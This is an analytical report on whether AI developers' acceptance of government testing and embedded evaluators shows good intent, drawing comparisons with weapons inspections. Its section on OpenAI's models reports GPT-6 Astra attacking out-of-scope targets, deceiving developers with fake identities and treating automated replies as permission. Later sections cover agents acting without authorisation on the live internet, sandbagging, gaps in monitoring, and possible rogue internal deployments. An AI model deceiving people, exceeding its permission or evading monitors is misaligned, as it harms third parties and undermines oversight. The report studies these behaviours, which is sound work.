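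No law required Anthropic to take part. In 2025 AISI called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". AISI did not disclose how long it had access to Mythos Preview, or whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards.

AISI first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. AISI then placed it in a simulated company network and told it to take over the whole network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

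With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but not that it could break into well-defended ones. The model failed a second exercise, which simulated industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the equipment.

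The public received the scores and these caveats. AISI also uses its results to help governments prepare and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses.

AISI did not mention having any power to delay Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself decided to offer the model only to selected organisations, and it announced this before AISI published anything. AISI's findings may have influenced that decision in private, but outsiders can't tell. AISI later received a newer version of the model, so its first scores were not for the final product.

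### From promises to agreements

Developers began promising this kind of access in 2023. In June, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would let independent experts help test their systems before release. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers backed government testing of new models before and after release.

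None of these promises was binding, and they did not specify what counted as access. In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but its summary did not name the developers. Two months later Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI any access before release, and that this access was limited. Both reports can be right, since AISI needed only one developer's cooperation to begin testing. Anthropic had already released its Claude 3 models without AISI testing them first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Meta objected to separate procedures in each country.

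The United States made more formal arrangements. In August 2024 its own institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, two weeks after release.

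### Who has an agreement in late 2026

CAISI added three companies in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table combines this announcement with those of AISI. The entry for Meta in the American column comes from Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026), which reported that the White House was pressing Meta to join.

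| Developer | Britain (AISI) | United States (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary collaboration | Since August 2024, later renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Voluntary collaboration | Since August 2024, later renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Partnership, extended in December 2025 | Since May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Partnership since May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
| xAI | None announced | Since May 2026 |
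| Meta | None announced | None by 24 June 2026 |

A developer may have an unannounced agreement with a government institute. Agreements also differ in purpose. Google DeepMind's 2025 memorandum with AISI, for example, concerns research.

According to NIST's outline of the American terms, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and specialists from other government agencies may take part. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST says the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no right to block a release.

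The US government can still apply pressure in other ways. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with customers approved one by one. The administration could have made the same request of a company that had never let CAISI test anything.

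The American system has since become harder to observe. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The public still had not seen it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The government then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

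CAISI, which the government has renamed CAISSI, has also stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

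Institutes can also test some models without an agreement with the developer. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Such a test may be just as useful to a government, but it provides no evidence of whether the developer is willing to accept scrutiny.

### What the tests of OpenAI's models found

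AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, and gave the model a simulated security exercise to see whether it would attack software outside the exercise.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some runs, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI then rewrote the instructions to list exactly what the model was allowed to attack, but it still occasionally attacked other targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning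 that the reply was probably automated.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. In an April 2026 experiment, an AI agent in one of AISI's closed test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

OpenAI released Astra with what it called significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, and AISI noted that the standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it had seen. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided the same day to halt the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its own researchers. The timing alone does not show that AISI's findings led to that decision.

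In December AISI reported on a harder exercise, a simulated company network with better security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had again switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

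### What an ill-intentioned developer would mind

Testing a model without its safeguards, as AISI did, could expose a developer that lies about what its model can do, such as a company that tells regulators its model is no use to hackers while privately selling it to hackers. A developer that openly advertises its model's hacking skill doesn't face that risk, and a high score might even help it find customers. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, so AISI's December result was broadly consistent with what OpenAI had told the public.

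A dishonest developer could also try to make its model underperform in tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. If institutes could catch sandbagging reliably, switching off safeguards for testing would better distinguish honest developers from dishonest ones. Until then, a developer that controls which version the institute receives can still cheat to some extent.

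Early access in itself is mostly the same burden for well-intentioned and ill-intentioned developers. An ill-intentioned developer gives up little by showing the government a model it is about to sell to everyone, but would be more reluctant to hand over one it planned to keep for itself. CAISI has tested unreleased models, though the developers may have been planning to release them later.

An ill-intentioned developer would probably mind publication of the findings most. Neither institute has said publicly that it may publish whatever it likes without a company's consent. But AISI's report on Astra was unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI either agreed to its publication or could not prevent it. An ill-intentioned developer would have reason to fear agreeing to publication or being unable to prevent it.

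Secrecy weakens the signal because a developer loses less if its ill intent is exposed. In the running example, an ill-intentioned developer loses 30 if exposed. If the institute keeps its findings private and merely asks for changes, the developer might lose only 10, and the chance of exposure needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 60%. On this reasoning, accepting a test from AISI is currently a stronger signal than accepting one from CAISI, even if the two institutes run identical tests. The comparison would change if CAISI could impose serious consequences in private, for example by advising other agencies not to buy from the company.

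When test results stay private, CAISI may know a good deal about a model, but everyone else knows only that the developer agreed to a test. The arrangement might even alarm a rival state. NIST says the agreements help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, and a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether officials who study a model's hacking skills in a classified facility also plan to use those skills.

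### Why companies agree

Companies may accept government testing mainly for benefits that an ill-intentioned developer would also want, such as free expertise. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown flaws, which its specialists combined with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success for the partnership and mentions stronger safeguards and increased adoption of AI among the benefits.

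Government contracts and goodwill may matter even more. The US government buys AI, can ask a company to slow a release, and has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. A company that helps CAISI may hope for easier treatment elsewhere. If this help and goodwill are worth 3 in the running example, and an exposed developer loses only 10 because findings stay private, the chance of exposure needed to deter an ill-intentioned developer rises to 90%, which no current test of a single model seems likely to reach.

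Testing can also create problems for the company whose model is tested. In July 2026 AISI ran two cyber exercises with live internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AI agents took unauthorised action on the real internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts, sometimes against real people. AISI knew of no resulting harm. Two of the cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI published its own account. The most serious involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both companies had submitted to a test and then had to deal with reports of their models' misconduct in it, a risk that benign developers also face when they cooperate.

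Several developers did not agree to government testing at once, which counts against the claim that agreeing has no drawbacks. Some withheld early access from Britain in 2024, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta still had not signed in June 2026. These delays don't show that the companies had worse intentions. Google DeepMind also signed 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, yet by Politico's account it had been the most cooperative of the leading developers in Britain. Legal advice, bargaining over secrets and relations with a particular government could all explain such differences.

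Suppose 95% of benign developers and 90% of ill-intentioned ones would agree to government testing on the current terms. An observer who was 70% confident that a developer was benign would become 71% confident after learning that it had agreed, or 54% confident after learning that it had refused.

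## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Embedded assessors can examine how a company trains and uses its models before release, including models it may never sell. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders do this with roughly the same access as an employee. Both companies have since signed agreements, so observers can compare the terms with what was promised.

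### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood had already tried the arrangement in their three-week pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Their two researchers studied OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents to find out how much of the agents' activity it covered and whether agents could disable or avoid it. CNA reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

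The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Testers who could only prompt a released model could not have made this estimate, because it concerns how OpenAI uses its models in-house.

OpenAI learned much more from the pilot than the public did. It received the full report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said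 they did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expected later evaluations to be more open.

Anthropic had let in an outsider even earlier. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours episode recorded in May, mentions a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) who had recently spent three weeks inside the company.

### When rivals tested each other

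In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for, among other things, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests. It ran these tests with some external safeguards switched off. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models for hallucinations, scheming, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), and whether they put the right instructions first when instructions conflicted. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

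A competitor has the skill to test a company's models well and no commercial reason to be lenient. But each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about it, which may have encouraged both to be lenient anyway. The exercise also covered only models that were already public, so it was very unlikely to expose a secret project. Embedded assessors are meant to examine the parts of a company that such tests can't reach.

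### Anthropic's pledge and its terms

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

The promises did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or what they could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

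Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment (making sure that models do what people intend). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. To reduce leaks further, METR's team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

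Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

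METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
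- The third tier adds employee-like access.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which Anthropic pays for. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture has more to lose than METR from a report that offends Anthropic, though it may still do careful work.

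### Publishing a conclusion without its evidence

METR's investigation of how quickly Anthropic is speeding up its own research shows how publication rights can work. It ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the investigation began before the pledge and is separate from it. METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

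METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, an estimate it also called very uncertain. METR published this on 5 November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and less than two months after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

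Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this conclusion, but it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Either type of company could give this reason. METR could say how much was missing, so readers at least know to treat the conclusion as expert testimony that they can't check.

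In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on which the report relied. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after that review, which is some evidence that it was not choosing its evaluators for their leniency.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and some of the assessors' own. Transluce writes in the most detailed of these, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

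The table also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. A dash means these sources give no detail.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | What happens inside models during training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
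| Length | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | — | — | A team on site; OpenAI must approve each member |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant code, training data and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
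| Contact with employees | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | — | — | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Pay | — | — | None for risk assessments | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
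| Publication | Two reports | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to conceal data just because the data is unfavourable.

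OpenAI's plans with METR are less settled. OpenAI says it "intends" to conduct two assessments, but there is only preliminary agreement on the second, which covers monitoring. METR would set its own priorities for the first, but only within one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which was that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

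Goodfire's work looks the least like an inspection, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Transluce has negotiated some useful protections. It can request more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

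### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

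Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, since an assessor studying a training run doesn't need the same records as one reviewing a set of tests, but they make it harder for outsiders to see what a given assessor lacked. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing capable assessors without being forced to, but that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise.

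OpenAI replied that no standard exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The argument about standards has some merit, because embedding is new and AEF-1 covers independent evaluations in general. But OpenAI could have promised less in September, or used METR's proposal or Anthropic's terms as a starting point by November.

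### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing.

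xAI was not among the four companies, though METR's *Featured Research* lists it with those that have provided access and tokens for METR's work. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, which encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. That commitment is looser than Altman's, because a company could meet it without giving the evaluator anything like an employee's access.

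### Which terms make exposure more likely

An embedded assessor can expose a harmful plan only if evidence of the plan falls within the scope of the assessment, the assessor notices it, and the assessor is able to tell others. If the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 90%, the probability of exposure is 36%. If narrower terms cut the first chance to 40% and the last to 60%, the probability falls to 12%, even though the assessor is just as skilled. In the running example, an ill-intentioned developer refuses an assessment if the probability of exposure is above 20%, so it refuses the broader terms and accepts the narrower ones.

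Assessors can examine more evidence when they have access to unreleased models and training records. An assessor with four months has time to notice things they might miss in three weeks. The right to publish a list of the requests a company refused also helps, because readers can then see what the assessor wasn't given.

A company that chooses who may talk to the assessors can keep the best evidence from them. If 20 people in a company of 1,000 know about a harmful project, an assessor who interviews 30 employees picked at random has about a 46% chance of meeting at least one of those 20. If the company draws up the list and leaves them off, the chance is zero. The rule about unlisted employees makes this worse, because an employee cannot report something in confidence to an assessor who must first tell the company, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

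The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding misconduct. Transluce may study an internal-only model but not publish the results, so a developer with bad aims would have reason to keep its most incriminating model internal. The board committee would still see Transluce's findings on such a model, but this protects the public only if the committee is willing to act against the company's management.

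All four assessments mainly examine whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company can prevent or detect it. They might uncover a plan by OpenAI's leaders to use an obedient model against others, but none is meant to find one. Giving assessors access like an employee's would help more, because people discuss plans in messages and meetings, although a few executives might keep such a plan from ordinary employees.

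### Reading the gap between pledge and contract

Altman's promise in September was at first little evidence of good intent, because an ill-intentioned executive facing public alarm about the Hugging Face attack would gladly have made it too. But it was specific enough for people to check whether OpenAI kept it, so breaking it could damage the company's reputation.

The narrower contracts are weaker evidence of ill intent if benign developers would often have narrowed them too. If half of benign developers and 80% of ill-intentioned ones would offer less than they had promised, an observer who was 70% confident that a developer was benign would be 59% confident after seeing such a contract. If protecting secrets is so difficult that 80% of benign developers and 90% of ill-intentioned ones would offer less, the observer's confidence would fall only to 67%. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes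 the second assumption less plausible, because a close competitor with similar secrets found a way to offer more. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic had already worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports.

The gap also bears on whether OpenAI describes its safeguards truthfully. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord but did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and he reads the omission as a retreat. But OpenAI disclosed that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and Transluce was free to state that its access fell short of an employee's. If OpenAI had wanted to present the pilot as employee-like access, it would have had reason to conceal both facts. OpenAI may have promised more than it was ready to give, which would explain the evidence at least as well as having something to hide. The first explanation will become harder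 to believe if the follow-up with Transluce in 2027 brings no broader access.

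## Why states with hidden weapons programmes accepted partial inspection

Several states let inspectors in while secretly developing forbidden weapons. They could do this because they had a large say in which sites, records and people the inspectors could examine. States have negotiated the terms of inspection for decades, while AI companies have only recently begun to do so.

### Scope and the chance of exposure

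Like embedded assessors, weapons inspectors can expose a hidden activity only if it falls within the inspection's scope and they recognise it. The probability of exposure, q, is the chance that the activity is in scope multiplied by the chance that inspectors recognise it when it is.

In the running example, trust is worth 10 to either type of sender, the common cost is 4, and a cheater loses 30 if exposed. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of the hidden activities that lie within the scope:

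| Who chooses the scope | Chance that it covers the activity | Exposure probability | What a cheater can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors | 50% | 45% | 10 − 4 − 13.5 = −7.5 |
| The cheater | 5% | 4.5% | 10 − 4 − 1.35 = +4.65 |

An honest state gains 6 from either inspection and accepts both, while a cheater accepts only the second. An observer can therefore learn a lot from a state's agreement to the first inspection but nothing from its agreement to the second. At this rate of detection, a cheater accepts any scope that has less than about a 22% chance of covering its secret.

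Better instruments hardly help when the scope is this narrow. Even with perfect detection, q in the second row would rise only to 5%, and the cheater could still expect to gain 4.5. Repeated visits to the same buildings don't help either, because every visit misses whatever is outside them.

### Iraq before 1991

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks called safeguards. When Iraq joined the treaty in the 1970s, inspectors mainly verified the nuclear material and facilities that a country had declared. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* explains that governments assumed a state planning to build nuclear weapons would not bother to join the treaty and negotiate a safeguards agreement, so joining would distinguish honest states from dishonest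 ones.

Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, had hundreds of buildings. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors, lists the four locations at the site they could enter before 1991: two reactors, a fuel store and a small plant for making fuel. The inspectors came in April and November, so Iraq could use even these buildings for other purposes between visits. After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq surrounded the site with an earth bank at least 30 metres high, which also hid it from view.

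Iraq did most of its secret development work in a part of Tuwaitha that inspectors had never visited, according to Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War (quoted in Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities*). Elsewhere, Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium (concentrate the isotope that bombs need) and a weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. In November 1991, a British minister told Parliament that the inspectors had reported no significant diversion of the material Iraq had declared, but that Iraq had circumvented safeguards anyway (Hansard, 1991).

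Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to a war that exposed its nuclear programme. After Iraq's defeat in February 1991, the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms in April that allowed inspectors to go anywhere at any time, interview anyone and see any document. Iraq declared on 19 April that it had no forbidden nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted only to a peaceful research programme and what the IAEA already knew about, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

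The first team arrived in mid-May and photographed Tarmiya. From the photographs, a veteran of the American wartime bomb project correctly concluded that Iraq meant to enrich uranium to about 5% in a large hall and further in a smaller one. On the second inspection, Iraqi soldiers fired at inspectors who were photographing a truck loaded with magnets for the enrichment machines. In July Iraq described Tarmiya in a new declaration, but it still called the programme peaceful in a letter quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry. An informant had revealed where Iraq was keeping its papers, and on the sixth inspection the inspectors found a document there proving that Iraq had been developing a weapon. They refused to leave without the papers and were confined to a car park.

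Inspectors with a narrow scope visited Iraq for years without discovering the programme, but inspectors with a wide scope uncovered its main parts within months. Wider access does not explain all of the difference, because after the war other governments also gave the IAEA intelligence they had previously withheld.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. According to the United Nations, it showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which would be too little for even a crude bomb. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

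The inspectors asked to wipe surfaces in the laboratory where North Korea had separated the plutonium, and North Korea agreed, although the rules did not yet require it to. Laboratories abroad could then analyse individual particles from the wipes. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes an element called americium. One form of plutonium then decays into new americium at about 5% a year, so the amount in a particle shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The particles appeared to come from three different operations.

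Other evidence contradicted North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that neither matched the waste.

The inspectors asked to examine two sites where they believed North Korea kept waste that could have shown how much more plutonium there was. In September 1992 North Korea had let them see the upper part of a building at one site, but they later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

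The samples proved that North Korea's declaration was false, but the IAEA could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) estimated that the country might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms.

North Korea misjudged the risk of detection when it gave inspectors access to the laboratory that could incriminate it. It apparently didn't know how much they could learn from a wipe. Suppose it thought inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering the undeclared plutonium there. In the running example, it would have expected to gain 4.5 by accepting. If the real chance was 90%, it should have expected to lose 21. A cheater decides based on how likely it thinks exposure is, so inspectors can sometimes catch one that would have refused if it had known more, although this particular surprise could work only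 once.

### The Soviet Union and the visits of 1991

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical agency. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

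In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2010) show that Soviet leaders decided to keep concealing it. In early 1991, however, Moscow invited American and British experts to four facilities. *Planning a Plague* reports that the visitors found aerosol chambers and other telling evidence, and that the Soviets continued the cover-up.

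Unlike the inspectors in Iraq before the war, these visitors went to places where weapons work had been done. But the visits covered at most a tenth of Biopreparat's sites, and the Ministry of Defence had its own laboratories. In September 1992 Russia agreed to more visits, but all five sites that British and American experts had visited by April 1994 were non-military (Hansard, 1994).

Defectors did more than the visits to expose the programme. Western officials were at first cautious about Pasechnik's account, but Alibek confirmed it after he reached the United States in 1992, according to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001). That April, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, issued a decree acknowledging the offensive programme. His officials said that all such work had stopped the same day, but The Spectator (1993) reported evidence of continuing deceit.

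The Soviet Union may have been able to risk the visits because Western governments had reasons to keep quiet about what they found. They were relying on the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in negotiations on German reunification and arms cuts, and public accusations could have weakened him. In the model, this lowers L, the loss from exposure. If L is only 5, a cheater can expect to gain 1.5 by accepting inspection, even with a 90% chance of being caught.

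### What the cheaters gained by accepting

The evidence about what these governments did is much better than the evidence about why. Still, each case fits at least one plausible motive:

- Legitimacy and aid: the treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Iraq could train scientists and buy equipment in the open, and because it was a member in good standing, its purchases looked less suspicious. Some of the equipment it later used in the secret programme had civilian uses too.
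- Time: North Korea put off the decisive inspections for months. It offered talks in Vienna instead of a visit, and gave inspectors to understand that a later team would receive the missing information. A state can also use a delay to hide evidence. The IAEA showed its board satellite images of a North Korean waste area before and after it had been covered with earth and trees.
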